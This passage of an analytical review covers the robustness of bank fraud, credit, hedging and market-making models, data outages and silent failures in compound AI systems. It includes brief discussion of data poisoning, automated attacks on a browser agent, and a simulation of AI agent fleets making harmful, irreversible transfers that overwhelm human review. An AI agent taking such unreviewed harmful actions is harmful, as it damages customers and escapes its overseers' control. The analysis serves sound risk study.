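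The thief also learns less from each attempt. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their automated search received the filter's confidence score every time. A shop's card terminal shows only whether the bank accepted the payment, and the bank may cancel the card after a few refusals. But criminal groups have many stolen cards and can share what they learn.

Zeng and colleagues sort the attacks into 17 kinds, but their evidence for finance is uneven. Several of the studies they discuss tested an attack on photographs or invented data, and they then argue that it would also work on credit or fraud models. They acknowledge that results are hard to reproduce because banks' data and systems are mostly private, and that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks. The attacks could still work against a bank, but this evidence doesn't provide a reliable estimate of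 how often.

The survey also shows that hardening a model by frequent retraining carries a risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. In one study of insurance fraud, researchers switched 5% of the training labels between fraudulent and honest, and the share of fraud the model caught fell from 88% to 47%.

An outsider would struggle to change one label in twenty at a large bank, but a slower attack seems more plausible. In another study in the survey, an attacker added a few misleading examples each time a model retrained. The model's error rate was only 0.73% after ten rounds but 30% after 15. The data were artificial and very simple, so the exact figures mean little for a bank. Still, a bank that retrains its model on every new disguise should keep a set of verified payments outside the retraining process and test each new version on them.

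The fraud model seems closer to the image classifier than to the chat assistant. Its inputs are numbers, and the bank can list fairly well which of them a thief can change and by how much, so hardening is a reasonable first step, provided that the allowed changes include mixtures. For an assistant that reads free text and can move money, limits on its actions should come first.

### A result that would settle the dispute

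The two sides could agree on a test of whether hardening keeps making attacks harder. A bank would give outside attackers full details of a hardened fraud model and pay them a fixed amount for each disguised fraud they got through a copy of the live service. The service would show them only acceptances and refusals, which is all that thieves see. After each round, the bank would retrain the model on the successful attacks and include some new attackers in the next round.

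The measure to watch would be the number of attempts and hours of work each successful attack took. If that effort doubled from round to round, including for attackers who used types of disguise not seen in training, supporters would have shown that hardening protects against more than the last attack. If it stayed flat over, say, ten rounds, the critics would be right that the bank was paying to block attacks that thieves had already replaced.

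A second group would attack an unhardened copy for which the bank had put the same amount of money into spending limits and extra checks by investigators. Comparing the money lost and the number of honest customers refused in the two groups would show which purchase was better. OpenAI could partly answer this sooner by publishing how much computing its automated attacker needed to find each successful attack on successive versions of the browser agent.

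## Market dislocations and whether past data can prepare a model

A market dislocation may be unlike anything in a bank's records, whereas a new method of card fraud usually has something in common with older ones because the thief still has to buy something with another person's card. The next crisis could fall outside every scenario the bank has tested and every set of changes it has used in training, so people disagree about whether past data can prepare a model for it.

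Supporters of testing and training point out that a bank needs to foresee the effects of a crisis but not its cause. A bank that had rehearsed a month of closed shops would have been better prepared for the Covid-19 pandemic, even if the scenario had been a flood. Critics reply that a crisis also changes what familiar signals mean, and that older records cannot show how.

### Bank models during Covid-19

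Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, reported on an August 2020 Bank of England survey of 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of the banks (about 35%) said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, probably because figures such as unemployment and the number of borrowers pausing their mortgage payments had moved sharply. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too.

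The survey recorded only whether an effect was small or large, not how much accuracy the models lost or what the errors cost. The experience does not seem to have discouraged the banks, since half of them said machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations and none said they had become less important.

Bholat and colleagues distinguish data drift from concept drift. Suppose that before a lockdown a bank sees 1,000 online purchases a day from merchants the customer has never used, and 100 of them are fraudulent. During the lockdown it sees 10,000 a day, and 100 are fraudulent. The growth in these purchases is data drift, and the fall in the chance that one of them is fraudulent, from 10% to 1%, is concept drift.

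The bank can spot the first change the same morning by counting payments. It learns of the second only when investigators finish their checks or customers report thefts, which can take weeks.

The earlier replay of closed shops would reproduce both changes, but real thieves also change their methods. In a lockdown they might set up fake shops selling face masks, and the previous year's payments contain no such fraud to replay.

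The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* calls for checking models more continuously while they are in use, instead of validating them once. According to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*, the Bank also concluded that nobody could have forecast the downturn from data alone.

More recent market shocks are harder to use as evidence. The Bank of England judges in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that the UK financial system stayed resilient while events in the Middle East unsettled markets. That assessment covers the financial system as a whole, and a bank can stay solvent even when its models perform badly.

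### Whether models are easier to fool in a crisis

An attack can also happen during a dislocation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Danielsson (2026) calls this a "double coincidence". He argues that a cyberattack that would be a costly incident on a calm day would have deepened the crisis on 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash. If models were also easier to fool at such times, a bank that tested its defences only in normal conditions would overestimate them.

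Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, claims that they are. Baviskar took consumer loans made in 2014 and 2015 through Lending Club, a US lending platform, and sorted them by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. The 166,027 loans from times when the VIX was below 15 counted as calm, and the 100,976 from times when it was above 20 counted as stress. Baviskar left out the rest.

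Baviskar trained a separate model on each group to predict which borrowers would default. Both models were collections of decision trees with the same settings. Baviskar then attacked each model on 2,000 test loans from its own group, using ten steps of PGD and changing each feature by up to 0.1.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

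| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUROC after the attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| AUROC lost | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Accuracy lost | 40.45 points | 38.15 points |
| Rise in "expected loss" per loan | $333.91 | $320.05 |
| Rise in share of defaulters missed, median cut-off | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Rise in share of defaulters missed, top-10% cut-off | 4.3 points | 4.1 points |

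The stress model lost 1.97 times as much AUROC as the calm model. Baviskar calls this ratio the Risk Amplification Factor and concludes that stress nearly doubles a model's vulnerability.

### Problems with the loan study

Nobody can predict loan defaults perfectly from an application form, so the AUROC of 1.0000 before the attack suggests that the models' inputs revealed the outcome. Lending Club's public loan files include entries made after the loan, such as the amount recovered from a borrower who had defaulted. Baviskar attributes the perfect score to features that separate the two groups unusually well, but does not name them. If those features include later entries, the attack altered records that no applicant could have changed, and neither model resembles one a lender could use.

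Which model the attack damaged more also depends on the measure. Accuracy fell further and expected loss rose further in calm conditions. Baviskar says slightly smaller exposure per loan in the stress sample offset the greater fragility. However, the formula for expected loss uses the model's predicted chance of default, not actual defaults. A rise of about 200% therefore mainly means that the attacked models predicted much higher chances of default, probably for borrowers who went on to repay. A lender that refused these borrowers would lose business, but not the amounts in the table.

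Some of the figures for missed defaulters are impossible as described. In the calm test, 348 of the 2,000 borrowers (17.4%) defaulted. A lender that flags the riskiest 10% flags 200 people, so it must miss at least 148 defaulters, or 43% of them. Baviskar reports that only 2.9% were missed before the attack. The cut-offs must therefore differ from the study's description, which weakens its claim that, at the median cut-off, the attack raised missed defaults almost three times as much under stress as in the calm test.

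The attack is doubtful because decision trees give PGD no useful gradient. Baviskar estimated one by changing each feature by 0.0001 and checking whether the score changed. A tree's score changes only when an input crosses a cut-off point, so such a small change would usually have no effect, and the attack would leave that feature alone. The two models' results may differ partly because of how many cut-off points lie very close to the data.

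Even a sound version of this experiment would provide little evidence about dislocations, because the stress model had already been trained on stress loans. A bank entering a crisis has to apply a model trained in calm conditions to stress loans, and nobody tested that. There was also no US recession in 2014 or 2015, and the two groups' default rates differed by less than one percentage point. The calm model also had 64% more loans to learn from, which might explain why it held up better.

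Baviskar argues that models' explanations shift before their predictions fail, which could provide an early warning. Baviskar scored how consistent the explanations stayed under attack, partly using a language model as the judge. The score was 0.90 in calm periods and 0.68 in stressed ones. But the study measured explanations and predictions after the same attack, so it cannot show which changed first.

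With 2,000 test loans in each group, the difference in AUROC is probably too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unknown. A better experiment would remove every feature recorded after the loan was made, train one model on loans from a calm period, and attack it on both calm-period loans and loans from a real recession. Until someone does this, a bank should not use the factor of 1.97 to set its safety margins.

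### Training a hedging model on worse markets

Trials of adversarial training for trading offer better evidence on whether training can prepare a model for market conditions missing from its data. One use is hedging, which means offsetting a possible loss. Suppose a bank sells a customer the right to buy a share for £100 next month. If the price rises to £120, the bank loses £20, so it holds some shares beforehand to offset that loss. In "deep hedging", a neural network learns from thousands of simulated price paths how many shares to hold each day.

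He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, trained such networks against an adversary that alters the price paths. The adversary has a budget for the whole collection of paths instead of a fixed limit on each one:

( (1/*N*) Σ *dₙ*^*p* )^(1/*p*) ≤ *δ*

*N* is the number of paths, *dₙ* is the largest change to any price on path *n*, and *δ* is the budget. *p* controls how far the adversary can concentrate its changes. With four paths, *p* = 2 and a budget of 1, the adversary can move every path by up to 1, or only one path by up to 2. As *p* grows, the rule approaches the one Mądry and colleagues used, which sets the same limit for every input.

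Hardening helped most when data were scarce. With 5,000 simulated paths, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 6.21 on new paths and the hardened ones 2.86, a reduction of 54%. The loss is an average over the worst outcomes, in the simulation's own units. With 100,000 paths, the figures were 1.950 and 1.947, so hardening made almost no difference. The pattern was similar when the researchers shifted the settings of the simulated market by up to 10%.

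This result supports hardening models for crises, since a bank has very few crises in its records. But the networks trained on 5,000 paths lacked examples of an ordinary market. A 10% shift is also mild, and a real crisis may follow different rules.

The researchers then used real share prices. They fitted one simulated market to the 250 days before 8 March 2020 and another to the widest range of conditions seen since September 2008. They trained ordinary and hardened networks on each, then tested all four on 30-day stretches of actual prices from March 2020 to September 2021. Lower scores are better.

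| Company | Recent data, ordinary | Recent data, hardened | Range since 2008, ordinary | Range since 2008, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.292 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Amazon | 0.297 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.315 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 0.199 | 0.169 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Google | 0.261 | 0.240 | 0.380 | 0.397 |
| Microsoft | 0.327 | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.278 |

Hardening the networks trained on recent data improved the result for all five companies, by between 8% and 42%, but hardening those also trained on older crises made it slightly worse for all five. Adding the older crises seems to have done more harm than good even without hardening, since the ordinary network trained on the wider range did worse for four of the five companies. He and colleagues suggest that outdated conditions can mislead a model.

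In a second test, however, the ordinary network trained on the wider range beat the one trained on recent data for every company. This test used one stretch of prices per company, beginning on 9 March 2020, in the middle of the crash. The longer test mostly covers the recovery, so training on data from 2008 may have helped during the crash and hurt afterwards, though one stretch per company is weak evidence. The 300 stretches in the longer test also overlap heavily, and only about a dozen could be fully separate.

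Hardening took about ten times as much computing, or roughly ten hours instead of one for the more complex simulated market. With a training budget of 0.1, hardening slightly raised the network's loss on unaltered paths, from 1.919 to 1.980, but cut it from 7.14 to 4.32 under an attack five times the size of that budget.

The bank still has to choose *δ*. In the simulations, the researchers chose it by checking performance on more paths from the same market, and the best value fell from 0.5 with 5,000 paths to 0.005 with 100,000. A bank using this method with plenty of calm data would choose a tiny *δ* and have little protection against a crash. To prepare for a crisis, it would have to choose a larger *δ* by judgement and accept worse performance in normal times.

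### Training a market maker against an adversary

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell an asset at any time and earns the difference between its buying and selling prices. Its main risk is holding a large amount of the asset when the price falls. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a simulated market maker against an adversary that could change the market at each of 200 steps.

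The adversary controlled up to three things: which way the price drifted, how often orders arrived, and how quickly orders declined as the market maker quoted worse prices (a measure of the market's depth). The researchers compared training against this adversary with training in a fixed market and in one whose settings varied at random. They then tested every version of the market maker in the fixed market.

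| How the market maker trained | Average final wealth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 |
| Random market | 66.7 | 11.8 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Adversary controls depth only | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Adversary controls price direction only | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 |
| Fixed market, small penalty for holding stock | 66.1 | 7.4 |

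Training against the full adversary cut the variation in the market maker's wealth by 44% and lowered its average wealth by about 3%. Training on randomly varied conditions hardly helped, which supports searching for the worst conditions instead of sampling many. But almost all of the benefit came from the adversary's control of the price direction. A market maker trained against an adversary that could only slow trading learned nothing about the danger of holding stock. Developers therefore have to know roughly what will hurt a model before adversarial training can protect it.

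The last row weakens the case for adversarial training. A small penalty for holding stock, with no adversary, achieved most of the same reduction while giving up about half as much wealth. One advantage of using the adversary was that nobody had to tell the market maker that large holdings were dangerous.

Spooner and Savani's simulated market was also calmer than a crisis, because they kept the size of random price movements fixed. In a real dislocation, that size can multiply within hours. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) removes some of the other simplifications by having each order make further orders more likely and letting trades move the price. It judges robustness mainly by the average of the worst tenth of results, which is closer to what a firm needs to know about a crisis.

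*Robust Market Making* (2025) lets the market maker decline to quote at all. That option could save a firm in a crash, but its customers would find it harder to trade when they most needed to.

### Spare models, simple rules and people

A spare model offers little protection against a dislocation if it was trained on data from the same years as the original. The bank's second fraud model could have a different design and still flag a surge in online shopping as fraud, because neither model was trained on examples of honest customers behaving that way. The two models might not disagree more than usual, so the alarm that would have caught the failed device feed might not go off.

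A spare model trained on a different period might do better. The hedging results suggest keeping one network trained on recent prices and another trained on conditions since 2008. But the bank would have to recognise a crash early enough to switch networks, and the recovery early enough to switch back.

Simple rules also rely on assumptions from the past. The bank's £500 limit on payments to unfamiliar merchants would turn away thousands of honest customers in a lockdown, but a person can see why the limit is failing and change it within minutes. Retraining the model requires new payments that the bank has labelled as honest or fraudulent, which take weeks to collect.

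People also know things that are not in the data. An investigator who has read that the shops are closed can understand why customers are buying groceries online without seeing a thousand examples. In the earlier replay, investigators who picked their 3,000 checks at random from the 8,100 flagged payments would find about 333 of the 900 frauds each day.

Suppose instead that the fraud team sets the software to let through small first purchases from supermarkets and pharmacies. This removes 5,500 payments from the queue, including 150 frauds. The investigators can check all 2,600 that remain and find 750 frauds a day, more than twice as many as without the exemption. The exemption allows £30,000 of fraud a day. Fraudsters could also learn to exploit it, so the team would need to review it every few days.

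However, a dislocation can quickly reach the limit of human review. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates the problem in a fleet of AI agents that carry out tasks for a firm's customers. Each agent's chance of going wrong depends partly on a factor the whole fleet shares, so one trigger can affect many agents at once.

Shared failures are harder to stop than independent ones, even if the average number of failures is the same. Suppose a firm has 100 agents, each of which goes wrong on one day in 100, and its staff can review ten suspicious actions a day. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails on a typical day, and the staff can easily check it. If the failures are completely shared, all 100 agents fail together on one day in 100. In the simulation, a reviewer who checks a harmful action blocks it 90% of the time, so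 the staff would check ten of the 100 harmful actions and stop about nine.

The simulation also makes each failure worse once the trigger arrives. The chance of a harmful action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, and a typical action does 2.5 times as much damage. A measure of recoverability falls from 0.85 to 0.25. If that is the share of the damage the firm can undo, the expected lasting damage per step rises more than 500-fold. The chance of an irreversible transfer rises from 0.5% to 10%, and the median transfer is $80,000.

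These figures are assumptions, not measurements. The paper notes that the model would have the same structure if the agents wrote software instead of handling money. The model follows one fleet through a failure, so it illustrates how review can collapse but doesn't estimate how often this would happen at a bank or how far the trouble would spread to others.

### When many firms use similar models

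The way other firms' models react can also harm a bank. Bholat and colleagues found that smaller UK banks were buying more data and models from outside suppliers during the pandemic, and warned that firms using the same model could start to "herd". If several banks rented the same fraud model and one of them wrongly refused a customer's card during a lockdown, the others would probably refuse her cards too.

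In financial markets, similar models can make a shock larger. Suppose ten funds hold the same share, and each fund's sale pushes the price down by another 1% of its starting value. If every fund's model sells after a fall of 5%, a 5% shock triggers all ten sales and the price ends up 15% down. If the models instead sell at 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, only the first fund sells and the fall stops at 6%.

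No fund would discover this from its own stress test, because each would simulate a 5% fall, add the effect of its own sale and expect a total fall of 6%. Finding the real figure requires testing all the funds together.

This kind of crowding is older than modern AI. In August 2007, according to the newsletter Future Nexus, many successful hedge funds that traded using mathematical models lost heavily at almost the same time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a similar account of the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices: traders and programs that each responded correctly to their own inputs together amplified a shock that none of them had caused.

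Newer models may behave differently from one another. ECB researchers simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund, using language models for some investors and reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, for others. According to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*, some of the reinforcement-learning programs withdrew together, as in a bank run, partly because earlier losses had taught them to avoid risk. The language models coordinated less but were harder to predict. The researchers concluded that financial stability may depend as much on the type of AI as on the state of the economy.

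*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by contrast, cites evidence that trading agents built on language models inherit and amplify herding. Both findings could be right, since agents that trade on the same headlines have more reason to move together than investors facing a single decision about a fund. Replacing one kind of model with the other would therefore be a risky way to reduce herding.

The most obvious emergency measure is to switch the models off. The Bank of England is researching "kill switches" for AI trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that a kill switch would work as well as suspending trading on an exchange, because other systems may depend on the AI and shutting it down might cause more disruption than it prevents.

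A firm can reduce that danger by keeping a simpler way to trade available and by enforcing limits, outside the model, on the size of its orders and holdings. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found no such external limits in the academic trading schemes it reviewed. The limits also need to vary between firms. If every market maker's software stops quoting after the same fall in price, each firm protects itself, but customers have nobody to trade with.

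## Partial data outages and models that keep answering wrongly

When some of a model's inputs fail, the repair is often easier than in a market dislocation, but the model may keep giving wrong answers until somebody notices.

Engineers disagree about what to fund first. Some would train the model to work without any one data feed. Others would buy a second feed, because training cannot recover lost information. A few would fund outage detection and stop using the model when a feed is lost, since a plausible wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

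### How a gap becomes a number

Most models need a number for every input, so when a value is missing, the software that assembles the inputs has to supply one. Suppose the bank's device feature measures how unfamiliar the customer's phone or computer is, with zero meaning the usual device. If the feed stops and the software fills in zeros, every thief appears to be using the victim's usual device. This is how the model in the earlier example could drop from catching 80% of fraud to catching 50%.

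The software could write the average from past payments instead, but that still removes the difference between the thief and the customer. It could also repeat the last value received, which works well for a few minutes with a wind turbine, whose output changes gradually. But with a stolen card, the last value describes the real customer's phone, so repeating it is no better than writing a zero.

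Imputation means filling a gap with an estimate, and the better methods base it on the inputs that still arrive. A purchase at an odd hour from a new merchant probably comes from an unfamiliar device, so the software can enter a high value for the missing device input. The estimate adds no new evidence, but it is closer to what the model would normally receive.

Stale and corrupted inputs are harder to handle than missing ones because there is no missing value to fill in. For example, a supplier might reverse a code so that 1 means "familiar".

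A poor default value for missing data can even spoil a model's answers about things an operator still measures correctly. Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, using three networks of traffic detectors on Californian highways. They compared a model that forecasts each detector from its own history with one that pools readings from the whole network. On one network, pooling cut the squared error by 42.9% when every detector worked. The researchers then simulated the loss of half the detectors, filled the gaps with each detector's average, and scored only the forecasts for detectors that still worked. The pooled model was 7.4% worse than the model that used only each detector's own history.

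Estimating the dead detectors' readings from the live ones recovered most of the lost performance, bringing the pooled model's advantage back to roughly 34%. The researchers' own method, which estimates the model's internal representation of each dead detector instead of its readings, restored the advantage to 42.0%. On a second network, the simpler method recovered only about half of the lost performance, while the researchers' method recovered all of it.

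The new method adds about a third to the number of parameters, and it needs a list of the failed detectors. When Shabanpour and colleagues withheld the list, the error rose by 31% to 38%. They also chose the failed detectors at random. A real power cut tends to disable neighbouring detectors together, which leaves less evidence for the estimate.

### Training for missing inputs

Training against missing inputs is older than the version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues made standard. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, set it up as a game in which one player chooses the classifier and the other deletes the inputs that would hurt it most:

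minimise over *w*: ½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max over *x′* of [1 − *y* (*w* · *x′*)]₊

*w* is the classifier's weights, *y* is the right answer (1 or −1), and *x′* is an example with *K* of its features set to zero. The brackets with the plus sign turn any negative value into zero, so an example that the classifier gets right by a safe margin adds no penalty. The first term keeps the weights small, and *C* sets the balance between that term and the penalties. The worst deletions are the *K* features that contribute most to the right answer, so they are easy to find.

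The researchers compared an ordinary classifier with a hardened one on data with 20 invented features, one of which was far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test examples, the ordinary classifier made more errors, while the hardened one's error rate stayed roughly constant. Their hardened spam filter beat the ordinary one even with no words deleted, perhaps because both learned from only 50 emails and the ordinary filter relied too heavily on a few words. On a second collection of emails, the hardened filter lost its advantage after about 20 deletions, when both filters did no better than giving every email the same label.

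Training a classifier to withstand the worst possible deletion is not always best when data is lost by accident. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) and *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) trained classifiers for random deletions instead, and both found these classifiers more robust than Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method on handwritten digits. The later paper found the clearest gain when more than half the pixels were missing. But both papers also deleted pixels at random in their tests, which favoured classifiers trained on random deletions.

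Real data losses are often not random. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that sensors in fusion experiments tend to fail when the plasma is most unstable, which is when operators most need a prediction. A thief can also deliberately block the device data that a fraud model uses. If the model was trained only on random gaps, it will have learned that missing data is unrelated to fraud, and the thief can exploit this.

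In *Towards Resilient Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues (2024) trained models to forecast electricity prices, demand, and wind and solar output under the worst-case loss of inputs. These models performed better than imputation and nearly as well as models retrained without the missing inputs. Retraining is the ideal, but it needs a separate model for every combination of missing inputs.

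Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, looked for a way to approach that ideal with less computation. They forecast a wind plant's output from 24 recent measurements at eight neighbouring plants, plus a weather-based forecast that was always available. Training a separate model for every combination of missing measurements would take almost 17 million models. Their algorithm finds the few measurements whose loss matters most, learns separate parameters for when those are missing, and uses adversarial training for the rest.

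Repeating the last measurement worked best when each gap lasted only 15 minutes, with the new models close behind, but the new models were clearly better when gaps lasted longer. In the harshest test, each measurement was missing about two thirds of the time. A single set of parameters, trained for any possible loss, had an error of 16.06% when forecasting 15 minutes ahead, worse than repeating the last value. Such training can push the weights on all the measurements towards zero, because any of them might disappear. The error fell to 7.51% with 20 sets of parameters and 7.43% with 100, which was still nearly three times the 2.58% error with no data missing.

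The bank has an easier problem because each of its feeds usually fails as a whole. Four feeds can fail in only 15 combinations, so the bank could train a spare model for each combination, or start with one that uses no device data. Its software would switch to the spare model whenever it would otherwise write a zero.

### Faults that leave no gap

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models against ten kinds of sensor fault, including steady drift, random noise and a reading stuck at one value. The models estimated quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as a tyre's temperature or a battery's charge, in nine datasets. The researchers corrupted one sensor at a time, at 20 levels of severity.

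Every model did worse than a constant guess under at least one fault, and a stuck reading did the most damage on average. The table compares an ordinary neural network (a transformer) with three hardened versions of it and with XGBoost, a collection of decision trees. The last column is calculated from the researchers' published averages.

| Model | Rise in its own error under faults | Error under faults, against the ordinary network | Error on clean data, against the ordinary network |
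|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72% | – | – |
| Trained with random sensors removed | 48% | 10% higher | 27% higher |
| Trained with PGD | 25% | 3% lower | 33% higher |
| Pretrained to repair simulated faults | 27% | 11% lower | 20% higher |
| XGBoost, no special training | 28% | 19% lower | 9% higher |

The network trained with sensors removed had a higher error under faults than the ordinary one because it was less accurate to begin with, although all three kinds of training look successful in the first column. XGBoost had the lowest error under faults in the table without any hardening. That is encouraging for banks whose fraud models are also collections of decision trees, though none of the data concerned fraud.

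Removing sensors during training worked much better when the system knew which sensor had failed. When a detector flagged the faulty sensor and the software replaced its readings with their average, the error of the network trained this way rose only 3.4% above its error on clean data. This network had the smallest rise on all nine datasets, although its error on clean data was still the higher one shown in the table.

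The loss in accuracy varies from case to case. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), training with missing sensors caused no measurable loss on complete data. With four of eight sensors missing, it raised an event detector's AUROC from 0.741 to 0.982. With seven missing, the AUROC rose only from 0.543 to 0.586, little better than guessing, because one sensor did not carry enough information.

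The same limit appears when the lost input has no close substitute. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained a self-driving car's detector with whole sensors missing. The detector kept 85.2% of its normal precision score without cameras but only 67.3% without lidar, which supplies exact distances. The paper describes this as preserving essential safety margins, but a precision score does not measure whether a car can still drive safely.

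### What a second feed adds

People who favor buying a second feed of device data can cite these losses. When the first feed fails, a second supplier gives the model actual data instead of an estimate. A second feed also exposes errors that don't show up as missing data, because the two feeds no longer match.

The bank must then decide which feed to trust. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a working sensor with a corrupted one can be worse than using the working one alone. Corruption lowered the scores of leading systems that combine cameras and lidar by between 5 and 16 percentage points on a measure of how well they label a scene. A system that estimated each sensor's reliability and gave less weight to doubtful images lost only 1.2 points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competing system.

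Whether a second feed is worth its price depends mostly on how long outages last after someone notices them. Suppose the bank's alarm goes off five minutes after the feed stops, and its spare model catches 70% of fraud without device data, compared with 45% for the fixed rules in the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Loss if the repair takes an hour once noticed | Loss if the supplier is down for four days |
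|---|---|---|
| No alarm, noticed after 95 hours | £288,000 | £288,000 |
| Alarm only | £3,250 | £288,000 |
| Alarm, then fixed rules | £3,750 | £336,000 |
| Spare model without device data, no alarm | £96,000 | £96,000 |
| Alarm and second feed | £250 | £250 |

For a fault the bank can repair in an hour, the alarm prevents almost all the loss, and a second feed would save only another £3,000. If the supplier is down for days, the alarm alone does not help, and the bank needs either the second feed or the spare model. Software that can switch to the spare model when data are missing can also send an alert, so adding the alarm should cost the bank almost nothing.

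A model with a blank feed still beats the rules, but there is a much stronger case for stopping it when the data are corrupted. A reversed code could push the model below 45%, and Brandt and colleagues showed that a model can become worse than a constant guess. The bank could therefore keep the model running when a feed is blank, but switch to the rules when a feed is wrong and has no sound replacement.

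### How long wrong answers last

The 95 hours in the bank example is close to what one study of real incidents found. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies, and sorted all 150 into 23 kinds of failure.

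In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while giving wrong answers. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for turning text into numbers, but the part that processed users' questions kept the old one. The average match between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. Nobody noticed for nine days, until a user complained, because the search tool still returned the usual number of documents and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents. No data had gone missing, and each component was working as designed.

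The 51% is a rough guide to how common silent failures are. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause that had affected users or alerted staff, so they missed the failures nobody ever found. Counting those would raise the share and lengthen the delay. But they also left out most outages at cloud providers, which are easy to notice, and including these could lower the share. The companies' incidents also came from only a few organisations.

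### Catching bad answers automatically

Paul and Nandy then tested five protections on a system they built from six components, including a search tool, a language model and software that calls outside services. They injected 23 faults, one for each kind of failure, and ran each 100 times with and without each protection.

| Protection | What it does | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a failing component | Failure spread to 0.4 components instead of 3.8, an 89% cut | Under 2 milliseconds; 30 seconds of fallback answers once it opens |
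| Quality gate | Checks the output of one component before the next uses it | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 milliseconds (median) |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and connections | Share of requests affected fell from 78% to 28% | 18% more memory at peak |
| Meaning check | Tests whether an answer is plausible and relevant | Caught 81% of well-formed but wrong outputs | 80–150 milliseconds |
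| Typed interface | Enforces the agreed data format between components | 92% fewer failures where components connect | 5–15 milliseconds per connection |

The circuit breakers had to monitor answer quality as well as errors, because most failing AI components still report success. One quality gate measured how well the search results matched the question and failed any set with an average score below 0.62. It would probably have caught the faulty index on the first day.

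A bank could accept these delays, since 120 milliseconds is a small part of its two-second limit. Most of that time went to checking a language model's facts, and counting blank device records would be much faster. Where even a short delay matters, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gate in the background, so that it raises an alarm without delaying the answer.

A gate that catches 73% of silent failures still leaves the bank with a large loss. If a failure like the one in its device feed costs £3,250 when caught and £288,000 when missed, the average is about £80,000 per failure, and missed failures account for 97% of it. The bank would gain far more from catching a few of the missed failures than from responding faster to those it already catches.

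With three or more protections in place, the average recovery time fell 71%, from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. But the baseline system had only basic monitoring. Many teams already use retries with increasing waits, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they should have tested against those too. All the results come from one small system under controlled conditions. The researchers also took the faults from the same list they had used to design the protections, so an unfamiliar fault might get past more of them. They don't report how often the gates rejected good answers, which a bank would need to know before letting a gate block payments.

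In one incident, they report that a threshold of 0.85 changed in its seventeenth decimal place when it passed between two programming languages, failed an exact equality test, and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. This cannot have happened quite as described, because standard double-precision numbers near 0.85 are about eleven times further apart than that. A computer would store both values as the same number, and the test would pass. A misprint with one zero too many could explain the discrepancy, or the software may have compared the numbers as text. The error doesn't affect the measured results, but it suggests that nobody reproduced the incident before publishing it.

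### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service.

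The cars had lost one input, the colour of the lights, but they could detect the loss, and their cameras and other sensors kept working. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion.

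The company says that detecting the problem and waiting for help had worked in smaller outages. It failed when many cars needed help at once. For example, if cars reach 1,000 dark signals in an hour, ask for help at one in five, and get two replies a minute between them, 80 requests will be waiting at the end of the hour, and the newest will wait 40 minutes. With half as many dark signals, no backlog would build up. Stopping is also a poor fallback in the middle of a junction, because the car blocks everyone else.

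Waymo could have found this limit with a stress test that simulated a whole district without traffic lights and added cars until the replies fell behind. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have shown the problem, because that car would have received its reply promptly.
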